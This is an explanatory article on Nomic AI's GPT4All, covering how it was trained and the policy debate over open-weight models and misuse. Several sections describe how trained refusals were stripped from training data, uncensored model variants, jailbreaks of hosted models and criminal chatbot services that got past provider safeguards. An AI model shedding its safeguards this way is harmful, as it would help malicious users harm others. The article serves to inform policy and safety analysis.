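# Nomic AI and GPT4All in the debate over open-weight AI and misuse

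## What GPT4All was and how it was made

GPT4All was originally a chatbot that Nomic AI, a small startup in New York, released in March 2023. Nomic later used the name for several other models and then for a desktop program that runs models from many other groups, so "GPT4All" can mean either the models or the program. The first chatbot ran on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. Nomic also published everything anyone would need to rebuild it: the training data, the code, and the weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

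A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. OpenAI instead kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, and users could only send requests to the model. Through 2023 and 2024, researchers, companies and governments argued over which arrangement is safer, and GPT4All became one of the examples because it was early, cheap and very popular.

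### The setting in March 2023

The story of GPT4All starts with the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests. A few days later, Guzman (2023) pointed out in Fortune, in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*, that anyone could now download the model and do what they liked with it.

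A raw LLaMA model makes a poor chatbot because Meta trained it only to continue text. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Here each example pairs a request with a good answer, and these pairs are expensive if people have to write them. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) showed a cheaper method in *Alpaca*. They started from 175 hand-written pairs and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the version with about seven billion weights, for under $100. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

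In a blind comparison on everyday requests, such as writing an email or a social media post, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result spread widely, though the judges were the five student authors and each test was a single exchange. Taori and colleagues themselves reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, the model it copied. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

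The next day OpenAI released GPT-4. Nomic's team wrote later that year in *GPT4All*, its history of the project, that OpenAI's technical report gave virtually no detail about the model's design, data or training (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023). People could use GPT-4 only through a website that limited their usage and was unavailable in some countries. Within eleven days, a strong base model had leaked, a university group had published a cheap method for turning it into an assistant, and OpenAI had released the best assistant in the world as a closed model. Several groups of developers, including Nomic, set out to build open alternatives.

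### A million answers from GPT-3.5

Nomic collected its data from 20 to 26 March and described the work in a short technical report released with the model and also titled *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues). Nomic took its prompts from three existing public datasets, whereas the Stanford group had asked OpenAI's model to invent most of its instructions. The first dataset held general requests to an assistant, the second was a sample of programming questions from the site Stack Overflow, and the third, P3, contained older language-processing exercises rewritten as prompts. Nomic sent these prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets a program query a model, and saved about one million prompt-response pairs.

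Nomic then cleaned the data with Atlas, its own tool for drawing a large collection of texts as a map with similar texts close together. The team first removed pairs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed to respond or had produced malformed text. In the later paper, they also counted refusals, in which a model declines a request, among the discarded material. After this first step, 806,199 pairs remained. On the map, the P3 examples formed large, uniform clusters because many of the prompts were nearly alike and drew one-word answers. A chatbot trained on them would presumably have learned to answer in one word. Nomic dropped the whole P3 subset of 368,594 pairs, nearly half of what remained, and ended with 437,605.

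The final dataset was still more than eight times the size of Alpaca's. The API bill was about $500, roughly what Stanford had paid for Alpaca's 52,000 answers from an older model.

### Training a thin layer on top of LLaMA

Nomic fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on those pairs with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, and the training software has to keep extra numbers in memory for each one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights instead.

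A layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix of weights $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a second term:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$ is a small number. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. In LLaMA 7B, each attention matrix $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, for example, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the finished model is no bigger or slower than the original. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and matched or exceeded the results of full fine-tuning.

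Nomic's training run went through the 437,605 pairs four times and took about eight hours on a rented machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Anand and colleagues estimated that repeating it would cost $100. They spent about $800 on computing because they also paid for several failed runs. With the API bill, the whole project cost around $1,300 and took four days. These figures exclude the cost of developing LLaMA, which Meta had paid.

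Nomic's first evaluation was limited. On a set of test requests, the company measured its model's perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the reference answers. The model did better than a publicly available copy of Alpaca. Anand and colleagues called the evaluation "in no way exhaustive", and it could not show how far the model fell short of GPT-3.5, because they compared it only with another small model trained to imitate a larger one.

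### Fitting it on a laptop

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. A model with seven billion weights therefore takes up 14 GB, all of which a computer has to hold in memory to run the model at a tolerable speed. Many laptops in 2023 had 8 or 16 GB of memory in total. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 3.5 GB.

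Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, too few if one set had to serve the whole model. The software therefore splits the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and stores a scale factor for each block, according to the unsigned notes in *GGUF Format & Quantization*. If a block's scale is 0.01, the software stores a weight of 0.0312 as the whole number 3 and later reads it back as 0.03. Each scale takes 16 bits, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total for a model with seven billion weights to about 3.9 GB. Real files are close to this size. In the Debian project's copy of the documentation for llama.cpp, a free program for running such models, LLaMA 7B, which has slightly fewer than seven billion weights, shrinks from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. Rounding loses some quality. According to Sagrista, in *GGUF quantization guide*, the loss depends on the format as well as the number of bits,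 and a good 4-bit format can beat a crude 5-bit one.

Nomic built on existing work. The stated goal of llama.cpp's *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++* was to run a 4-bit LLaMA on a MacBook. By 13 March, a week before Nomic collected its first answer, hobbyists had the 7B model running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* noted at the time that the Pi needed ten seconds for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nomic added a much larger set of training answers and a ready-compressed file, so that a person with a laptop could download and use a local model, which runs on the user's own machine and sends nothing to a provider.

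### From a model to a catalogue

Nomic created the GitHub repository on 27 March, the day after it stopped collecting data. Within a week of release, more than 20,000 people had starred (bookmarked) it, and several hundred had attended a hackathon in New York. Many of them wanted to use the model in a business but could not, because Meta licensed LLaMA for research only and Nomic's notice, which also mentioned OpenAI's terms, prohibited commercial use.

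Nomic responded by making GPT4All-J. It repeated the procedure on GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model that the research collective EleutherAI had released in 2021 under a licence that allows commercial use. The team also added conversations of several turns, as well as poems, raps and short stories. To produce the prompts for this creative writing, they filled in a template with a type of writing, a noun and a person to imitate. The resulting model was usable but weak. For the next model, GPT4All-Snoozy, Nomic accepted LLaMA's research-only licence again to get a better base model, this time the 13-billion-weight version. It added training data from Dolly, a model by the software company Databricks, for a total of 739,259 pairs.

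By then Nomic was testing its models on seven standard sets of reasoning and common-sense questions. Anand and colleagues published the averages, with the untouched base models alongside:

| GPT4All model | Its average score | Base model | Base model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT4All | 60.3 | LLaMA 7B | 61.0 |
| GPT4All-J v1.0 | 58.2 | GPT-J | 58.4 |
| GPT4All-Snoozy | 65.3 | LLaMA 13B | 63.0 |

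OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 75.7. In the first two rows, training on hundreds of thousands of answers from GPT-3.5 left the scores unchanged or slightly lower. Snoozy gained 2.3 points, nearly all of them on a single test of yes-or-no questions. These tests don't measure how pleasant or useful a chatbot is, which fine-tuning clearly changed. Still, the results suggest that most of a GPT4All model's reasoning ability came from its base model, and that distillation mainly taught it to reply like an assistant.

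When Snoozy came out, it had the best average score of any model Nomic had tested, but it didn't keep that lead. Databricks, Stability AI and other organisations with far more money were now releasing open models, and people kept asking Nomic for compressed versions of them. Nomic largely stopped trying to train better models and began distributing other groups' models instead. It compressed them and built a desktop program in which users could pick a model from a list and chat with it without writing code. By 1 August 2023 the program supported over 35 models, of which Nous-Hermes2, from the group Nous Research, had the highest average score, at 70.0.

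GPT4All had over 50,000 monthly users and over 50,000 GitHub stars in August 2023, according to Anand and colleagues. When version 3.0 came out in July 2024, Nomic claimed more than 250,000 monthly users. Nomic's 2023 user count relied on data that users had chosen to share, so it may well have missed people, particularly those who wanted a private chatbot.

In July 2023, Nomic raised $17 million at a $100 million valuation in a round led by the investment firm Coatue (Krystal Hu, *Open-source AI model creator Nomic raises $17 million led by Coatue*, Reuters). The company, founded in 2022, had a team of four. Its two products were GPT4All, which was free, and Atlas.

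### GPT4All and Nomic since 2025

Nomic kept improving the program for another year and a half. It added a way to chat with one's own documents, support for more graphics cards, and, in January 2025, small models distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The release notes on Nomic's GitHub page list four versions between 23 January and 25 February 2025. The final release, 3.10.0, made it easier to connect the program to models hosted by OpenAI and others, even though its selling point had been that no data left the user's machine.

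After that the releases stopped. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gathered its data in May 2025, Nomic's latest recorded change to the code was from 19 March. The code was already numbered for a coming version 3.10.1, but 3.10.0 was still the newest release when aifoss.dev's *GPT4All Review 2026* (2026) appeared in May 2026. The page for Nomic's *Python GPT4All*, the companion package for programmers, still listed version 2.8.2 in late November 2026. Nomic has not marked the repository as archived and does not seem to have announced the project's end. But with hundreds of open bug reports and requests and no release in 21 months, GPT4All is, for practical purposes, unmaintained. People can still download it, and they still star the repository, which had passed 77,000 stars by June 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *GPT4ALL*.

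Nomic has moved to a different business. In November 2025 its chief executive, Andriy Mulyar, one of the original GPT4All authors, wrote in *Announcing a new Nomic Platform* (Nomic, 2025) that the company would concentrate on AI for architecture, engineering, construction and energy. He did not mention GPT4All. Nomic's web page for GPT4All, *Your Private and Local AI Chatbot*, now promotes the new platform below the description of the free program. The platform runs AI agents that check drawings against building codes and review contractors' paperwork, and in early 2026 Nomic listed it at $1,000 or $6,000 a month. Two large engineering firms, Aurecon and Arcadis, became investors as well as customers in September 2026 (Nomic, 2026).

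## Why critics worried about models that run outside a provider's control

Nomic no longer updates GPT4All, but downloaded copies still run, and Nomic cannot switch them off. Users like this, but critics of open weights objected because misuse of a local model can go unnoticed by anyone else. Requests to a hosted model pass through a company's servers, where the company can notice misuse and respond.

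### What a provider gives up

A company that hosts a model has several chances to stop misuse. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, covers most of what changes when a developer publishes the weights instead:

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines many harmful requests | They come with the weights, but users can train them away |
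| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them on every exchange | They run only if the user wants them |
| Logs | The provider can review how people use the model | The provider receives nothing |
| Closing accounts | The provider can shut out an abuser | There is no account to close |
| Later fixes | All users get the corrected model | Users can keep the old copy |
| Withdrawal | The provider can retire the model | Copies keep circulating |

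Once a model is downloaded, its trained refusals are the only safeguard left, and fine-tuning can remove them just as it can add them. Fine-tuning is also cheap; Nomic's final training run for the first GPT4All cost about $100. Not every would-be abuser needs the skill to do this, because one person can strip the refusals from a model and post the result for everyone else to download.

The worry is strongest for dangers that nobody notices before release. Suppose researchers discover that a year-old model gives real help with making a weapon. A company that hosts the model can block those requests the same day and search its logs for people who have already sent them. A developer that published the weights can release a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one, and the developer has no record of who they are.

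Users also get around the refusals of hosted models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, and some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The provider can watch for both and respond, but NTIA found that the same countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

### How GPT4All lost its refusals

Nomic removed refusals from GPT4All's training data, so nobody had to strip them out of the model after release. The base model, LLaMA, had not been trained to decline requests, so GPT4All could learn to do so only from examples in which GPT-3.5 had declined. Keeping fewer of those examples would make Nomic's chatbot refuse less often.

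Nomic's own accounts differ on how many refusals it kept in the training data. The later paper by Anand and colleagues lists refusals among the discarded data, but the original technical report does not. On the project's front page, Nomic AI also linked to a second version of the model, which it called a "secret unfiltered checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model), and explained that it had removed all refusals from that version's training data. This suggests that the ordinary version's training data still contained some.

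The accounts are consistent if Nomic's first cleaning removed only some refusals and Nomic removed the rest only for the "unfiltered" version. The name is confusing because Nomic filtered that version's training data more heavily than the ordinary version's.

The next model, GPT4All-J, supports this reading. According to Nomic AI's *Training GPT4All-J*, the company removed every instance of the phrase "AI language model" from the training data for version 1.1. For version 1.2 it also removed replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer". So the data for version 1.0 must still have contained such phrases, even though Nomic had cleaned it with the same tool as before.

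Nomic seems to have regarded refusals mainly as a nuisance. Anand and colleagues complained that GPT-4 refused a wide variety of queries with its "now infamous" opening about being an AI language model, and they listed this as a barrier to access. A filter for that phrase would also catch harmless replies, such as a chatbot explaining that it has no favourite film. Nomic's prompts were mostly ordinary questions and programming problems, so even the uncleaned data probably held few refusals of dangerous requests.

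Removing them barely changed GPT4All-J's average test score, which was 58.2 in version 1.0, 57.8 in version 1.1 and 58.6 in version 1.2. But these tests measured reasoning, so a model could score the same whether it refused every harmful request or none. Anand and colleagues did not report testing how often any version complied with such requests. In a short passage on limitations, they acknowledged that "unfiltered language models like GPT4All" could help malicious users produce dangerous content, such as instructions for building bioweapons, but they judged the concentration of AI in a few secretive groups to be the greater danger.

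When GPT4All grew into a catalogue, it added other groups' "uncensored" models, the community's name for models fine-tuned on data without refusals. Nomic's August 2023 list includes two, Wizard 7B Uncensored and Wizard 13B Uncensored. The smaller one averaged 59.8 on the reasoning tests, compared with 61.7 for the ordinary Wizard 7B. Users of the desktop program could therefore choose an uncensored model instead of one trained to decline some requests.

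### The public criticism in 2023

In July 2023, the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023) named GPT4All and FreedomGPT as examples of a new wave of "uncensored and loosely moderated chatbots", but the tests it reported were of two other models, WizardLM-Uncensored and Open Assistant. WizardLM-Uncensored would not explain how to build a bomb, but it offered several ways to harm people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, replied to a question about Covid-19 vaccines that the vaccines' makers "just want money" and don't care if patients die. It also suggested a biopsy for a lump on the neck and wrote a seduction scene. ChatGPT refused to write the seduction scene and refused requests similar to those put to WizardLM-Uncensored.

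So the article contains no evidence about how Nomic's own models behaved. It is still relevant to Nomic's catalogue, because the Wizard Uncensored models listed there appear to belong to the same family as the one the Times tested. Most of the answers the reporters got from the two chatbots were offensive or unreliable rather than dangerous. Thompson did not compare them with what a search engine would have returned.

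David Evan Harris, who had spent over five years at Meta managing teams that kept harmful content off Facebook and later worked there on responsible AI, made a more serious argument. In *With AIs Wide Open* (2023), a Mozilla podcast episode that also featured Nomic, he warned that "a sophisticated threat actor" could use an open model in a large influence operation. He meant something like an intelligence agency, with good hardware, a big budget and trained engineers. His example was Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, and he did not mention GPT4All.

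Open weights would give an agency like that secrecy. A campaign run through a hosted model leaves thousands of similar requests in a company's logs, which the agency could avoid by running the model on its own machines. It would gain little capability from a chatbot that fits on a laptop, and it could probably get a capable model somehow.

Nomic's co-founder Andriy Mulyar largely agreed about the danger. In the same episode he described how somebody could collect 10,000 people's Facebook profiles and build a chatbot that posed as a human to sway each of them before the 2024 US election, at practically no cost. He also said that Nomic had faced some backlash for giving more people access to models that could do harm, and responded that the technology was not going away.

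### How much harm do open weights add?

Many of these examples describe harm that people could also cause without an open-weight model. A con artist who wants a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) can write it himself, copy an old one or give ChatGPT an innocent-sounding reason for wanting it. If GPT4All writes him one that is no better, its release has added little harm. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow.

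NTIA built its analysis on this idea and set three conditions. The risk must be greater for open models than for closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller models. For decisions about restricting a future release, the new model must add to the risk from models already public, because nobody can take those back.

The third condition is sensible for a single decision, but applying it repeatedly is troubling because each new model will pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, however much the total danger has grown. NTIA partly recognized this problem and warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

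NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the available evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act, but admitted that the evidence might emerge only after a dangerous model had been released.

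None of this was specifically about GPT4All. NTIA's analysis excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which left out both the original GPT4All and GPT4All-J. Snoozy had 13 billion, but the definition also required high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, and nothing suggests Snoozy met that requirement. NTIA noted that the cut-off was crude, because better training can make a small model as capable as an older large one.

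### What criminals used, and what investigators can find

The best early evidence of real misuse comes from *Malla*, by Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024). They searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 chatbot services for sale to criminals, including WormGPT and EscapeGPT. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot. All of them offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites.

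Most of these projects and services ran on hosted models. Of the 198 free projects, 196 used models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and 174 of those used GPT-3.5, whose answers Nomic had trained on. The other two used an open uncensored model. The researchers identified the model behind seven of the paid services. Six used OpenAI's models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Llama 2. Criminals evidently found it easy to get past a provider's safeguards, and they had a good reason to do so. Only 21% of FreedomGPT's answers to requests for malicious code compiled (formed a program that a computer would accept), against 65% for DarkGPT, which used OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

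The chatbots' output was not very impressive. None of the nine services that Lin and colleagues tried could produce a working attack on either of the two software flaws the team tested. Volunteers recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of ordinary ones.

But one detail supports the critics. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, for reasons unrelated to crime, three of the paid services stopped working. FreedomGPT, which used an open model, was still running in March.

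The study also has a gap that favours the defenders of open weights. Lin and colleagues looked at markets and public websites, where a criminal who runs a model at home does not advertise, so their counts cover the visible trade in 2023 but little private use. They also failed to get into some of the paid services, including WormGPT, whose seller never gave them access after they paid.

GPT4All was not among the eight models they identified, and neither Thompson's article nor the Mozilla episode connects it with any crime. This is weak evidence that GPT4All is harmless, because a model that runs locally sends no record of its use to anyone who might report misuse.

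A local model does leave traces on the computer that runs it. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three programs for running local models on Windows and Linux, typed ten prompts into each and then searched the disks. The results depended on the program:

- LM Studio, a desktop program with a chat window, had saved every prompt and every answer, with the times.
- Ollama had saved the prompts typed at its command line but not the answers, and its history file left out prompts that came from other programs.
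- llama.cpp had saved nothing itself. The system's command history showed prompts that were part of the command that started it, but prompts typed during a conversation existed only in memory and vanished when the program closed.

Murtuza did not examine GPT4All, whose desktop program resembles LM Studio more than the other two. It may well leave similar records, but that is a guess. These traces don't replace a provider's logs, because a provider can spot misuse by someone nobody suspects yet. An investigator needs the suspect's computer, so somebody must already be under suspicion. Murtuza also assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk.

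### Three months behind

GPT4All was easy to defend in 2023 because it was weak. Even Snoozy scored ten points below text-davinci-003, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. That defence doesn't apply to the open models of 2026.

On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best publicly available closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

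These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. Still, by any of these estimates, when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, people will probably be able to download an open model with the same ability within a year, without the provider's filters and logs.

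NTIA's uncertainty about cyberattacks now looks dated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The US government has not restricted open weights. It debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

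The strongest open models also no longer run on a laptop, as GPT4All did. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with three trillion weights. Compressed as tightly as the first GPT4All, it would take up about 1.7 terabytes, more than 400 times as much as that model. Running it requires buying or renting powerful hardware. NTIA pointed out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests have a better chance of working. The models that people can run unmonitored on a laptop are still some way behind the frontier.

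### Removing dangerous material before training

If users can train refusals away, a developer can try to keep dangerous material out of the model's pretraining data. Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place, but if the model never learned the material, anyone who wants to misuse it must first train it on that material. Only the developer of the base model can filter the pretraining data. Nomic could decide which questions its chatbot declined to answer, but it had no control over the data used to pretrain LLaMA.

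The research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, about the size of the first GPT4All, and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data for some of them. They then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning those models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, whereas earlier safeguards had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it.

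Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its stated aim was to avoid publishing open weights that would extend what any AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a marginal-risk argument made by a developer about its own product.

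The filtering had a modest effect on the model's hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57-point gain.

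Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. Much of what it takes to make a pathogen is specialised knowledge that a model can lack, but a model that is very good at writing and debugging code already has most of the skills needed to find flaws in it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skill. One developer's restraint also achieves little if others don't share it. According to Moonshot, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test.

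## Nomic's case for open and local models

Nomic's founders knew that people could misuse GPT4All but released it anyway, because they thought it would be more dangerous for only a few companies to control language models. They also wanted outsiders to be able to inspect a model, and users to be able to ask it questions in private.

### Keeping AI out of a few hands

In the passage of their 2023 paper that mentions bioweapons, Anand and colleagues compared the risk of misuse with the risk of concentrating language model technology in a few hands. The key sentence is garbled in the preprint. It ranks "the risk of focusing on the benefits of language model technology" well above the danger of misuse, which, read literally, is an argument against Nomic. They almost certainly meant the risk of concentrating the benefits, because the previous sentence is about concentrating the technology in a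 few "increasingly secretive research groups". They therefore preferred to make the technology "as widely available as possible".

The passage does not estimate either risk. On Mozilla's podcast in October 2023, co-founder Andriy Mulyar was more specific about concentration. He expected people to get more and more of their information from machines, and he feared that a company like OpenAI could come to own "all the pipes for the information flow" and manipulate what comes through them. In this scenario the abuser is the provider, not an outsider as in his other example of chatbots that sway voters one by one, so the provider's own filters and logs protect nobody.

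Depending on one provider had already caused problems. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, describe how OpenAI cut off access to Codex, its code-writing model, with three days' notice. At least 100 research papers had used Codex, and other scientists could no longer reproduce their results. Critics of open weights consider the power to withdraw a model a safeguard, but in this case it harmed researchers. Nomic could not have cut off people who had already downloaded GPT4All.

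GPT4All did much more to spread the use of language models than the ability to make them. The barrier to making one was very low in one way, since Yuvanesh Anand led the data collection while he was a high-school student and an intern at Nomic, according to his biography in Duderstadt and Anand (2023), *Towards Explainable and Accessible AI*. But he could start from Meta's weights and buy his training answers from OpenAI. GPT4All-J used GPT-J's weights instead of Meta's but was still trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Building a base model independently takes far more people. On the podcast, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that about a thousand researchers and volunteers from 60 countries trained a base model called BLOOM together because none of them had the resources to do it alone.

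The reliance on OpenAI also weakens Mulyar's point about who shapes information. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of GPT-3.5's answers probably picks up some of its slant as well as its style. Mulyar answered that users who dislike how an open model behaves can retrain it on their own examples. Nomic did something like this when it removed refusals from its data. But most people who want a chatbot on a laptop will never fine-tune one, and they would have to notice the slant first. The later GPT4All catalogue fits Mulyar's ideal better, since users could at least switch between models from many groups.

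Another objection is that nobody can recall a published model, whereas a company that withholds one can still publish it later. When both risks are uncertain, this is a reason to wait. Mulyar's remark that the technology "isn't going away" is a decent reply for GPT4All itself. LLaMA had already leaked and Stanford had already published its method, so withholding GPT4All would have done very little to limit access to the technology. The reply is much weaker as a general rule, since the technology stays available partly because developers keep releasing it. Nomic might have answered that a monopoly over AI would also be hard to reverse, but neither Mulyar nor the paper developed that argument.

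Anand and colleagues also set no capability limit above which they would want a model kept closed. Luccioni called openness a spectrum and said the right point on it depends on the model, its data and its use. Someone who agrees with her can approve of GPT4All's release and still oppose publishing a model far better at hacking.

### What outsiders could inspect

Nomic's second argument was that people should be able to see how a model was made. Mulyar wanted models built "with everyone's view" into the process, and Nomic went further towards this than most developers did. It published its own work in full, but it could not publish what Meta and OpenAI had kept to themselves:

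| Part of the first GPT4All | Could an outsider examine it? |
|---|---|
| Nomic's prompts and GPT-3.5's answers | Yes, before and after Nomic's cleaning |
| Nomic's training code | Yes |
| The finished weights | Yes |
| The text Meta used to train LLaMA | No, Meta described its sources but did not publish the collection |
| How OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 | No |

When Nomic later built the desktop program, it published the source code for that as well.

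The published data were useful for checking Nomic's claims. For example, Nomic's accounts differ on how many refusals it left in the first model's training data. Anyone can settle this by searching the files for phrases such as "AI language model" and comparing the raw and cleaned versions. With a closed model, an outsider would have to rely on the company's account.

In a December 2023 talk, Brandon Duderstadt, then Nomic's chief executive, and Anand argued that researchers lacked good ways to make sense of the enormous datasets behind language models. They presented Atlas, Nomic's mapping tool, as one solution. Nomic sold Atlas, so it had a commercial reason to stress this problem. The company put four Atlas maps online for readers to explore in a browser, showing the first dataset before and after cleaning and the datasets for GPT4All-J and Snoozy. Atlas is good at revealing large patterns,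 such as the block of one-word answers that Nomic threw out, but a handful of dangerous or false answers scattered among 437,605 pairs would be much harder to spot.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who audits training data, explained on the same podcast why such inspection matters. She and her colleagues had found child abuse, explicit pornography and degrading text about minorities in collections that developers use again and again. One of their audits documented so much racism and sexism in a leading image dataset that it went out of use. Birhane complained that Meta had introduced Llama as open source and then described its data in one small paragraph of a giant paper. (This fits Llama 2 better than the first LLaMA, whose paper listed its main sources.)

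Birhane's argument only partly supports models like GPT4All. An auditor could read every example Nomic had added, but most of the problems she described would be in the far larger body of text that Meta had used to train the underlying model. Even when such a collection is public, independent researchers often lack the resources to go through it all. Her argument is also about data, which a developer can publish without publishing weights. Meta did roughly the reverse with Llama. Birhane acknowledged that bad actors can download open systems and said there was a balance to find.

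Liesenfeld and colleagues at Radboud University assessed the openness of 15 alternatives to ChatGPT, rating each as open, partly open or closed on 13 features, including code, data, weights, licence and documentation. The two most open projects were one built on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, and Open Assistant, whose volunteers wrote their own training conversations. All 15 were more open than ChatGPT, but many had inherited undocumented data from their base models, at most half had shared the data used to teach the model to follow instructions, and none had a peer-reviewed paper.

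The Radboud team later expanded the comparison to more than 50 models, as Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) recount. The final version of their table does not include a score for GPT4All. Alpaca, made in nearly the same way, received 4 points out of 14, while the leading model had 12.5 and ChatGPT 0.5. GPT4All would probably have scored higher than Alpaca because Nomic released its full weights and a ready-made package for programmers, though it would have lost points for LLaMA's data and licence. The table does list GPT4All's dataset among those used to build another chatbot, StableVicuna, but wrongly labels it "human", when GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The mistake suggests how easily people lose track of where data came from once other projects reuse it.

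Liesenfeld and colleagues were uneasy about training data written by other models. They described it as living off the human labour hidden in the source model, and they considered its effects at scale unknown. Their concern applies to GPT4All, which was trained on answers that Nomic collected from GPT-3.5. An auditor can read any of those answers, but to learn why GPT-3.5 gave it, they would need to know whom OpenAI paid to rate the model's outputs and what instructions the raters received.

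### Inspecting a model and predicting what it will do

Mulyar also said that the community audits everything in GPT4All. In context he meant the source code, which a programmer can read to see whether the program sends a user's questions anywhere. Publishing code makes an audit possible but does not prove that anyone competent has done one, and Mulyar did not name an audit. A user who downloads the installer also has to trust that Nomic built it from the published code.

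People can learn almost nothing about how a model will behave by reading its code. The program multiplies the user's words by billions of weights, and nobody can look at those weights and tell whether the chatbot will explain how to make a weapon or give different advice to men and women. The training data give better clues, but a model can combine what it has learned in ways that no single example shows, so somebody has to test it to find out how it behaves.

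Open weights make testing easier. A researcher can put a million questions to a local model without asking permission or paying for each answer, and can return a year later to exactly the same model. David Evan Harris, the podcast's main critic of open models, gave the example of a bank that might use a language model to help assess loans without anyone having systematically tested it for racial bias. With open weights, outsiders could run those tests. But someone still has to run them, and Nomic reported no tests of how GPT4All handled dangerous requests.

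Duderstadt and Mulyar founded Nomic to improve the "explainability and accessibility" of AI. GPT4All clearly made AI more accessible. It did less for explainability, because it let people see what Nomic had taught the model but did not explain why the model gives a particular answer.

### Privacy, and the monitoring it removes

Mulyar said privacy was one of the core reasons for building GPT4All. The podcast's host noted that OpenAI could use whatever people typed into ChatGPT to train future models. With a local model, a lawyer can ask about a client's contract without sending it to another company.

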